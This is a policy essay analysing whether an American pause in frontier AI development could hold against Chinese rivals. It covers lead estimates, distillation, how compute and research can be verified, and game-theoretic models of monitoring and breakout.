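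CAISI, the American government's testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an earlier model in the same series, lagged American models less in cyber than overall. It judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to an American model from December 2025, and similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute thinks the cyber gap is closing. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025.

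The measured length of a lead depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so public tests probably understate the lead.

These estimates are raw leads and don't show how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. Converting them to catch-up times requires a guess about how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. Under Gan's simple formula, catch-up time is twice the raw lead if diffusion supplies 80 percent of that progress and about 1.4 times the raw lead if it supplies half. A three-month lead would then last four to six months, and a seven-month lead 10 to 14. A nine-month pause would therefore outlast the shorter lead but not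 the longer one.

Unreleased models also make the gap harder to measure. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, while a Chinese company releases its own after one month. If the American model comes out three months before the Chinese one, the real gap is six months. Release dates can also overstate the lead, because a follower may not release its best model, and a covert programme would not appear in any of these comparisons.

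Judging whether a paused leader is still ahead requires comparing what the two sides have inside their laboratories, which published scores can't show. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its competitors moved closer to its best released model without necessarily moving closer to its best model. A company that stops training but keeps releasing finished models will seem to be advancing when it is not.

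### Does a leader that stops also slow its followers?

If Chinese companies mostly copy American ones, America might slow AI development worldwide by slowing its own. The AI Futures Project lists this among the benefits of domestic rules, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. The commentary *America First*, also from the summer of 2026, suggests that America might then not need a treaty. It admits that this is speculation and that nobody has measured how much of a foreign model's ability comes from American ones.

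The best evidence concerns distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates, from patchy data, that distillation may let a company approach the general abilities of frontier models with several times less compute. Only about four billion tokens (fragments of text) were enough to distil the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude.

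A distilled model can approach the model it learns from but gains little from it after that, which supports the shape of Gan's model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5 percent on a hard science test. When developers distilled it into four versions of Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models, the largest scored 62.1 percent and the smallest 33.8. To go further, the follower needs its own large-scale training by trial and error.

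When a leader stops training, its existing models stay on the market, and followers can keep distilling them until they have nothing left to learn from them. Some pauses would make this easier. The simplest version proposed by the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, some of whom may be distillers. Epoch AI points out that a company can instead keep its strongest models to itself or choose who may use them. Followers could then use distillation only to reach the level of the last widely available model, and would have to close the rest of the gap some other way.

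Ideas also keep spreading after a developer stops. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, a kind that works through a problem at length before answering, and several other developers released their own within months. Even a rival that learned a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, so the leader's last discoveries would still be reaching rival products well into a pause. Ideas could spread faster if researchers left the paused company for one that was still building.

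Followers probably would not stall once they had absorbed all this. MiniMax and another Chinese company, Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would have little reason to do if they could copy the results. DeepSeek has also developed its own methods, which American companies can copy. A one-sided stop would probably slow Chinese progress substantially, but only gradually. In the worked example, where diffusion starts at 80 percent, the follower is still moving at almost half its original speed after six months.

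A follower's progress on its own depends mainly on compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and doubts that copying and clever methods can fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage. It expects that American export controls on chips and China's difficulties in making its own will probably keep the gap from narrowing much for two or three years. It is less sure about later years because China may expand its chip production, and Chinese companies can already smuggle chips or rent computing abroad. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips the most important factor within America's control that could let China close the gap. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, but Epoch AI's analysis also suggests that chip access is important.

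In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion lengthens the 12-month catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens it by 1.3. If the leader uses the extra time to pause for longer, the probability of catastrophe falls from 29 percent to 18 percent in the first case and 24 percent in the second. This does not by itself show that restricting diffusion is the better measure, because the two measures are not equally severe. Halving growth leaves the follower's present research untouched, and slower growth has little effect within a single year.

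When catch-up time is twice the raw lead, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months. If a six-month lead would last only eight months, the same cut in the follower's own research still adds about 0.6 months, but the cut in diffusion adds only 0.2. Chip controls therefore matter more relative to secrecy when the follower's own research is stronger.

Gan's formula assumes that the follower closes a steady fraction of the gap each month, so it does not cover the theft of a model's weights, which gives the thief all of the model's abilities at once. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to prevent determined states from stealing weights. The AI Futures Project also considers American companies far from secure against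 states. If that is right, a single theft could erase a lead of any length, whether the leader is racing or has stopped.

A stop can still help here, because it gives the leader time to improve its security before it has anything more valuable to lose. Anthropic's six-week delay was partly meant to improve security. The AI Futures Project thinks a country that slowed its AI development while rushing to secure it might have a larger lead at superhuman levels than one that raced ahead and let a rival steal the result.

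## How much of a rival's AI programme can be seen?

A leader that stops has to notice if its rival does not. How soon it can notice depends on which part of the rival's programme it looks at. Frontier development needs thousands of chips, a lot of electricity, large buildings and people with rare skills, and outsiders can look for all of these. A new training method or an unreleased model is harder to detect because it may exist only as a file on a computer.

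### Chips, power and buildings

Chip purchases are the easiest input to track, because few companies can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips. If the manufacturers and their governments cooperated, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre. Scher and Thiergart also think that tracking critical equipment, such as the machines that print the finest circuits, would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

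Chips that buyers already own are a much bigger problem. There were millions of them by 2024, and as far as Scher and Thiergart knew, nobody had kept a central record of where they went. Sales figures give a rough total for each country, which smuggling and foreign rentals make less accurate. The figures don't show whether any of the chips are at undeclared sites. A missing chip is also hard to find because, unlike uranium, it isn't radioactive, and from a distance it looks like part of any other computer.

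Satellites can show a data centre, chip factory or power plant under construction, and intelligence agencies can look for unusual demand on the electricity grid. But an analyst probably can't tell from satellite images whether the computers inside a building are for AI, and may not even be sure that it is a data centre, though its cooling equipment can help identify it. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and probably only a small fraction hold AI chips.

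Scher and Thiergart think that a search for buildings may work if it only has to find very large sites, such as those with more than 50,000 AI chips. They expect that a state could too easily build smaller sites in secret or hide AI chips among other computers. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites. Scher and Thiergart would therefore rely mainly on tracking chips. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to better methods.

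### People

Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people could contribute to frontier models or advanced chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers tens of thousands a reasonable estimate of the researchers who matter to frontier AI. Either number is small enough that an intelligence agency could watch for unusual hiring.

A programme's staff are an outsider's best chance of learning what goes on inside it. Scher suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives them 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could also offer asylum to an informant's family. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention already have the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. These methods require no new technology, but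 Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, because it depends on how many people know the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

A small state programme with carefully chosen staff is probably the hardest to expose, and such programmes may shrink as AI systems take over research, because fewer people will need to know about it. Scher expects copies of an AI system to be considerably harder to detect than human researchers, but thinks closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring people.

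### Training runs, ideas and unreleased models

Anyone can test a released model, so released models reliably show the minimum that a developer can do. Testing can also reveal cheating, and Scher's catalogue of methods includes checking a developer's models for gains in ability that its permitted work can't explain. But a rival can hide its progress by not releasing its models.

Generally, only a data centre's operator can see a training run. Even an inspector inside the building would have to distinguish training from inference (answering users' requests), which runs on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outside measurements such as power use would be enough to tell them apart, since a determined state could afford to disguise its training. They are more confident in combining the measurements with a temporary look at the code. The inspector would record how much power an approved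 job draws and later check that the readings still match.

Another method is to split the chips into groups of perhaps 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry text to and from users, but not the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. This needs only modest changes to existing equipment, and inspectors can check it without seeing any code. However, it might also block permitted services that handle images or video, and new training methods might need less communication between groups.

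Small experiments are much harder to find. Scher cites an analysis of two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of the models' algorithmic innovations using fewer than eight H100s (an advanced AI chip from 2022) or the equivalent. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable".

This is a problem for the strictest of the proposed agreements. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored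 site.

An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them running at half speed would need about two weeks to reach the lower limit and four years to reach the upper one. Training a large model in a single unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow under the rule. But half of the innovations in Scher's example would have fitted into a cluster of half the permitted size.

The draft therefore bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher guesses that criminal penalties would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its former level, but calls this speculative. The threat of prison might well stop companies and academics, but it would not stop a state from breaking its own law. The state's researchers would still need bigger trials at some point, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and bigger trials are easier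 to detect.

Unreleased models are the least visible of all. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called Model 2, which it had no plans to release. Knowing about such models can change an outsider's estimate of how fast a company is moving. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could argue that the company had made one sudden jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. The internal models rule this out, and adding the latest raised one estimate of the company's speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9.

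### What the verification studies consider feasible

The four main studies differ in what they would check and in how much of it could begin soon.

| Study | What it would check | Available soon | Needs development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are, whether known chips are training a large model, and whether test results are genuine | Chip registries, chip counts and cameras at declared sites | Secure location tracking built into chips (at least two years); security processors fitted beside existing chips (one to two years, plus a year to produce and install) |
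| Baker and colleagues | Any rule on models, data or code, where developers use thousands of chips for months | Whistleblower programmes, interviews, national intelligence | Security features in chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, power sensors |
| Scher and colleagues | A halt to large training runs and to research towards superintelligence | Mandatory reporting, intelligence, short-notice inspections, inspectors with constant access to chips | Tamper-resistant controls on chips, which would allow more uses and fewer inspections |
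| Scher | A ban on certain AI research | Whistleblowers, interviews, search warrants, full-time auditors | AI that can review a company's code reliably; better lie detection |

Scher and Thiergart say that most of their methods need years of research, but they think many agreements could be verified very soon, because inspectors with enough physical access would not need the undeveloped technology. Baker and colleagues are more cautious. They found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but expect that states could get around the chip-based methods and the monitoring devices until research has advanced a good deal. In the meantime, states would have to rely mostly on informants, interviews and spies. Aaron Scher of MIRI is an author of three of the four studies, so their opinions are not independent.

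How much of a rival's AI programme can be seen depends heavily on how much access states would grant in practice. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in any member country, which has no right to refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power.

All four studies also assume that the parties have an agreement or are at least somewhat willing to be inspected. A leader that stops on its own can't count the chips in its rival's data centres or interview the rival's staff. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and single out national intelligence as one that a state may be able to use unilaterally. The leader can also use satellite images, data on chip sales, released models and information from defectors. Together these sources might reveal a huge new site, but they would reveal much less about what the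 rival is doing at known sites.

### What it means to find nothing

Suppose a leader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is cheating, and that its search would catch a cheat half the time. Among 100 such rivals, 30 would cheat and the search would catch 15. The other 15 would look the same as the 70 honest ones, so if the search finds nothing, the chance that the rival is cheating is 15 in 85, or about 18 percent. If the search catches 90 percent of cheats, it misses only three, and the chance falls to 3 in 73, or about 4 percent.

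In general, if the leader starts with a probability c that the rival is cheating, and the search catches a cheat with probability d, then finding nothing leaves a probability of

**c(1 − d) / (c(1 − d) + 1 − c).**

How sure the leader must be before holding back depends on the payoffs. In Katzke and Futerman's more demanding example, America should hold back only if it is at least 90 percent sure that China will too. If the weaker search finds nothing, the leader is 82 percent sure and should keep racing, while the stronger search would make it 96 percent sure, enough to hold back. For a leader that starts with a 30 percent suspicion of cheating, the search would have to catch about 74 percent of cheats to make restraint rational. If being two thirds sure were enough, that leader could hold back without searching, because it was already 70 percent sure.

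Several weak detection methods can together catch most cheats if they fail independently. Six such methods that each caught 30 percent of cheats would together catch 88 percent. This is the appeal of Baker and colleagues' six layers, which they describe as largely independent. But three of the six rely on people talking or on spies finding out, so a state that kept its programme small and its staff loyal might defeat all three.

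The detection figures also need to specify a time period. A search with a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat within a year, at a steady rate, has less than a 6 percent chance in the first month. Finding nothing in that month would lower the estimated chance that the rival is cheating only from 30 percent to about 29 percent. If the rival was cheating, it would by then have used up a month of the leader's advantage.

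Searches can also produce false alarms, since a satellite analyst may mistake an ordinary data centre for a secret one. If the search with a 50 percent chance of success also wrongly flags 10 percent of honest rivals, seven of every 22 alarms will be false. A leader that resumed racing at every alarm would be racing against an honest rival about a third of the time.

All these detection rates are invented. No inspection regime for frontier AI is operating, so there is no record of successes and failures from which to calculate real rates.

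### Why a rival might refuse inspection

A leader could improve its chances by asking for more access, but the rival may have good reason to refuse even if it is honest. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), consider this the main obstacle to arms control. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's weapons to assure its rival that it is complying, but the same information may help the rival attack or defeat those weapons. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would prefer one to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in the dispute over Iraq's weapons after the Gulf War, the great-power rivalry between the world wars, and the Cold War.

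In AI the most sensitive secrets are the code and the trained models. Scher and Thiergart think that by the time governments need international verification, this information might be as closely guarded as the location of nuclear weapons. A leak would also help a rival catch up. A leader that opened its laboratories to prove it had stopped development might therefore have to resume sooner.

Engineers have proposed several ways to check a claim without revealing the information behind it. In one, a data centre records the jobs it runs and sends some to a second data centre that both sides trust. The second data centre repeats part of the work and reports only whether the results match. In another, secure hardware runs only software that both sides have approved, so one side can test the other's model without being able to copy it. Scher suggests that AI could review a company's code and research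 documents and report only signs of a violation. The time a chip takes to respond to signals from servers around the world could also show roughly where it is, without a site visit.

These methods could confirm that a rival has stopped without revealing how good its models are, but both sides would have to believe that the shared data centre leaks nothing and that neither of them has hidden a back door in the secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and doubt that present chips could withstand a well-funded state. Restricting the connections between groups of chips seems more practical in the near term because it exposes no code.

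### What an invited inspector could see at Anthropic

The same conflict appears even when a company invites the inspector. In 2026 Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to judge whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they give it access to their models. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. According to Mowshowitz, the data included test scores for internal models, the compute that Anthropic used for each kind of training, and forecasts for a future model.

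METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. It thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and it confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and progress on messier work may have been slower. Anthropic might also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

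Outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted one of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Much of METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either.

Readers can't check much of METR's published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security, though with a friendly inspector. Anthropic could be right about the danger, but the developers whose reaction matters most are the ones it withheld the evidence from, so they have to trust METR's conclusion.

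Less sensitive questions may be easier to answer in public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk that AI agents inside the companies would go rogue. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. Evidence about rogue agents probably helps competitors less than evidence about how to do research faster.

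METR's access let it learn things that were not in the public documents. In May, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report Anthropic issued in February did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

In August Anthropic published another risk report, which said that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. A doubling could meet a threshold in the company's safety policy if AI was responsible for much of it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR, which also saw the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures there. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell from it how close the factor was to two.

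METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not. The researchers had months of data and could question the people who produced it, but still disagreed because much of the evidence had more than one reasonable interpretation.

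Anthropic has admitted to being late to notice an acceleration in its own development. When it filed for its share offering on 26 October, it warned investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" until afterwards. On 2 November it amended the filing to add that this had already happened. Zinner attributes the delay to the evidence, much of which, according to the filing, "is derived from lagging indicators". Test scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished.

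Pacing is harder to observe than a pause, because a company's own staff know whether it is training a new model but may not know for months whether it has slowed down. A rival government relying on spies and satellites would probably find out even later.

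## Is there time to answer a secret advance once it is found?

A government that discovers a rival's secret programme gains little unless it can respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the government's arms control agency, made this argument in "After Detection—What?" in January 1961, eight months before the Soviet Union abruptly resumed nuclear testing. The debate at the time was mostly about how to detect violations. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, quotes Iklé's warning that even a high chance of detection will not deter a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

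Iklé's earlier study for the RAND Corporation, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), listed four things a cheat might fear: world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military steps that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement, and military steps that go further. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people soon forget. The injured government might also hesitate to punish the cheat if doing so would upset policies it cared about more. Iklé also thought that merely restoring the old military balance might not deter a cheat, who would gain if undetected and be no worse off if caught.

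If a leader in AI answers a rival's secret advance by restarting its own development, it only restores the situation that existed before it held back. This threat may deter better than Iklé feared, because a rival that prefers mutual restraint to a race is worse off when the race resumes. But the leader has to be able to restart in time, and the rival has to believe that it would.

### From the first evidence to a restart

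The leader must first collect and confirm evidence of a secret advance, which makes up the detection delay. It must then decide what to do and get back to full speed, which makes up the restart delay. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START, the treaty to reduce strategic nuclear weapons, made a similar division. As Gan notes, it separated gathering information, judging how much any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time.

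Confirming a secret advance can take a long time because other people have to believe the evidence. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its proxies of using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia but failed to convince many allies, some of whom concluded that America could not keep its evidence straight. In 1998 the Clinton administration bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and apparently never persuaded its critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts adds that allies may dispute evidence because arguing is easier than joining in a punishment.

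Evidence about AI would probably be even easier to dispute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), a critique of a proposed agreement between America and China, compares the problem with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect missiles in flight, and each side knows that the other can detect them. A dangerous advance in AI has no such signal. The critique likens this to having no warning of a nuclear attack except the consensus of a panel of experts "notorious for disagreeing among themselves".

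The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long based the timing of its inspections on conversion time, the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) estimates this at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their compounds and mixtures, one to three months for material in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume the state has already built its factories, tested its methods and made the other parts of the bomb. They exclude the time needed to transport the material and assemble the weapon.

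The agency uses conversion times to set its timeliness goals, which *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes as target detection times for each category of material. These goals determine how often inspectors visit. Even with legal access, the agency does not always meet these goals. According to a 2017 book page from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), in 2000 the agency fully met its timeliness goals for material directly usable in weapons at 85 percent of the relevant facilities and partly met them at another 7 percent.

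An AI agreement could copy the IAEA's method and base its inspection schedule on how fast a rival could catch up. But the IAEA's deadlines cover only detection. If inspectors discovered a diversion on the last day of the conversion time, they would have met the deadline, but nobody would have time to react. Conversion times also stay roughly constant because they depend on chemistry and engineering, whereas a rival's catch-up time in AI can fall even while both sides keep their promises.

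### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Suppose two countries stop capability research but keep buying chips, which they use to serve customers and do safety research. The gap between their best models stays the same. If the follower then starts a secret programme, it can use all the chips it bought during the pause, so the longer the pause has lasted, the faster it can close the gap.

With compute doubling every six months, research capacity in Gan's model doubles every year. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up if it began cheating at the start of the pause needs 8.61 months if it begins at month 12, 7.10 at month 18 and 5.74 at month 24. Its research capacity quadruples over the two years, but its catch-up time falls by only about half, because in this example the follower mostly copies the leader and copying does not speed up with compute. If it relied entirely on its own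 research, its catch-up time would fall to 28 percent of the original.

Suppose a leader needs eight months to respond: four to collect evidence, two to confirm it, one to decide and one to restart. If the rival begins cheating at month 12, the leader is back at full speed about 18 days before the rival catches up. If the cheating begins at month 18, the leader is nearly four weeks too late. From about month 14, an eight-month response is too slow, even if nobody has yet broken the agreement and the visible gap has not changed.

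A treaty therefore can't safely set one detection deadline for its whole duration. The parties would have to inspect more intensively as the pause went on, or restart sooner. More intensive inspection costs more, and Gan's model includes a game for analyzing when the two countries would no longer be willing to pay for it.

### The price of deterring a breakout

At each review date in the game, both countries pay for monitoring and then secretly choose whether to keep pausing or advance. A country's payoff is C = 2.5 if both pause, T = 3.2 if it alone advances and gets away with it, R = 1.0 if both race, and S = 0.6 if it keeps pausing while the other advances. Without monitoring, this is a prisoners' dilemma, so both would race.

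The payoffs assume that survival is worth 1 to each country and that control over what comes afterwards is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out. The assumed chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8, or 1.0.

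Let m be the rate at which monitoring would produce a finding against a cheat, in findings per month, and let w be the response window in months. A cheat gets caught in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). If it does, its rival restarts and both get R. Cheating does not pay as long as

**m ≥ ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] / w.**

With these payoffs, the logarithm is 0.383. A 12-month window requires about 0.032 findings per month, so a cheat would go undetected for 31 months on average. This surprisingly lax rate gives only a 32 percent chance of catching the cheat within the window, but it is enough because a 32 percent chance of 1.0 and a 68 percent chance of 3.2 average out to the 2.5 the country gets by complying.

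The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Each unit of m lowers each country's payoff by 27, and mutual restraint gives each only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will agree to more than 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings per month. At that rate, monitoring deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls below it at month 18.9, after which the agreement can no longer hold.

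| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of restraint after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but each would be left with 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

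A government might reasonably want more than a 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time. A 90 percent chance would require 0.19 findings per month even at the start, and would impose a loss of about 5.2 on each country, more than three times what it gains from restraint. The highest rate of findings that both countries would accept gives a chance of about 49 percent. In this example, the agreement works only if governments accept that a rival reckless enough to cheat anyway would probably succeed.

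### What lengthens or shortens the agreement

The last supportable date depends heavily on the assumptions. In the table, the window is the time available to answer a breakout at the start of the pause.

| Change to Gan's example | Window at the start (months) | Window needed (months) | Last supportable month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.9 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.4 | 31.8 |
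| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.8 | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 8.9 | 10.9 |
| Leader would win 60% of control in a race | 12.0 | 11.2 | 2.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute but is still six months behind | 4.4 | 6.9 | never |
| Equal rivals, and a 12-month head start is decisive | 12.0 | 6.9 | 12.4 |
| Both do the same safety research | 12.0 | 5.4 | 25.5 |

Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the agreement going until so little of a 36-month pause remains that a cheating rival could not catch up before the leader restarts on schedule. Each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months.

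Rivals that are more alike have less time to respond. Deterring a follower with as much compute as the leader takes 2.7 times as much monitoring, and no agreement with such a follower can begin at the basic price. An agreement could begin at half that price, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months. If two countries have equally good models, the one that cheats has no gap to close, so a breakout puts it ahead at once. An agreement between them can work only if the cheat needs a substantial head start to gain a decisive advantage, and no agreement holds if six months is enough.

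China might need only about eight months, rather than 12, to close a six-month gap. By interpolation between Gan's cases, a rival that caught up that quickly would keep to the agreement for only about the first four months.

An agreement lasts longer if it makes restraint more valuable. In one version, the follower promises to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors check this along with the pause. In the simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by about a third. Gan applies the same cut to the game, lowering the risk under mutual restraint from 10 percent to 6.8 percent. Restraint is then worth 2.6, so cheating is less tempting and the countries will pay more for monitoring. Together, these two effects make the agreement last until month 25.5.

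### When a threat to restart is empty

Gan's game depends on the leader restarting after it catches a cheat. With the basic payoffs it would restart, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Restarting gives the leader back half the control over the future, which is worth 2 if it survives. Its chance of surviving is 60 percent, so the expected gain is 1.2. This outweighs the 0.6 in extra development costs and the 0.2 it loses because restarting makes it less likely to survive.

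But in the game, a race has a 40 percent chance of killing everyone, half the 80 percent in the scenario on which Gan based the rest of the model. At 80 percent, the regained control is worth only 0.4, less than the extra development costs alone, so the leader would rather be overtaken than join the race. A rival that understands this can cheat openly, and monitoring will not deter it.

Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable. In Gan's calculation, the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months, and the agreement then holds until month 10.4. If a race carries a much lower risk of 28 percent, the threat is credible from the first day, but restraint is worth less, so the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

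Gan defends the game's milder risks as representing the stakes that governments perceive. That is fair, since governments act on what they believe. But the main result of 18.9 months then depends on both governments seeing a race as dangerous enough to avoid but still safe enough to resume.

### Chosen payoffs and secret losses

The payoffs are invented. Gan says that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and also chooses the monitoring cost as an illustration. The model is useful for showing what makes an agreement last longer or shorter, but its specific result of month 18.9 is not a sound basis for planning a treaty.

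It also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious defeat. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader. But the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, at month 39.6, because the follower can no longer copy once it is ahead and its own research is slow. The breakout would be dangerous only if the follower could use its temporary lead to do something decisive, such as disabling the leader's data centres.

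In the game, the cost of monitoring includes only money and effort, not the loss a country suffers when inspectors learn its secrets. If that loss were as large as the direct cost, the total would in effect double, and the agreement could not begin.

### False alarms

In Gan's game every finding is true and both sides accept it. In reality inspectors will sometimes accuse an honest country. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter modeled a similar problem in a cartel whose members agree to keep output low so that prices stay high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so when the price drops, it can't tell whether another firm cheated or demand was weak.

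In Green and Porter's model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below an agreed level, and return to cooperation after a fixed period. Price wars therefore break out even though nobody cheats. The firms know this but still have to carry out the punishment, because if they forgave every unexplained fall in price, each would have a reason to cheat.

The same reasoning can be applied to Gan's game. Suppose false alarms are equally likely for honest and dishonest countries, and any alarm leads to a race. False alarms then reduce the rewards of complying and cheating by the same proportion, so the monitoring needed for deterrence does not change, but the agreement becomes less valuable. If honest countries face a 20 percent chance of a false alarm, the expected gain from restraint falls from 1.5 to 1.2, the critical window lengthens to 8.6 months, and the agreement lasts only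 until month 12. If the chance is above about 43 percent, no agreement can begin.

Checking an alarm before acting on it reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond. If an extra month of checking eliminated all false alarms in this example, the agreement would last until month 14.8, so the check would be worth the delay. If the check took two months, the agreement would end at month 10.9, and the countries would do better to accept the false alarms.

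A temporary punishment, like a cartel's price war, would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it may be hard to arrange in AI. Firms can raise prices again after a price war, but countries that have trained stronger models during a short race cannot easily give up what they learned, so they would begin the next pause at a more dangerous level of capability.

### Could Plan A pause for five years?

The most detailed proposal for a long pause is Plan A, which Thomas Larsen and colleagues published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. The Project recommends this year-by-year scenario but does not predict it. In it, America and China make a deal in 2029, let capabilities rise under joint limits, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors count chips and audit the data centres where all permitted training happens.

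Five years is more than three times as long as Gan's agreement lasts in the basic example. But compute would grow about a thousandfold in that time in Gan's model, and much more slowly under Plan A. One of the plan's supplements, quoted in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* (2026), has the stock of compute growing by 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034 to 2040. At the middle of this range, it would grow about tenfold in five years.

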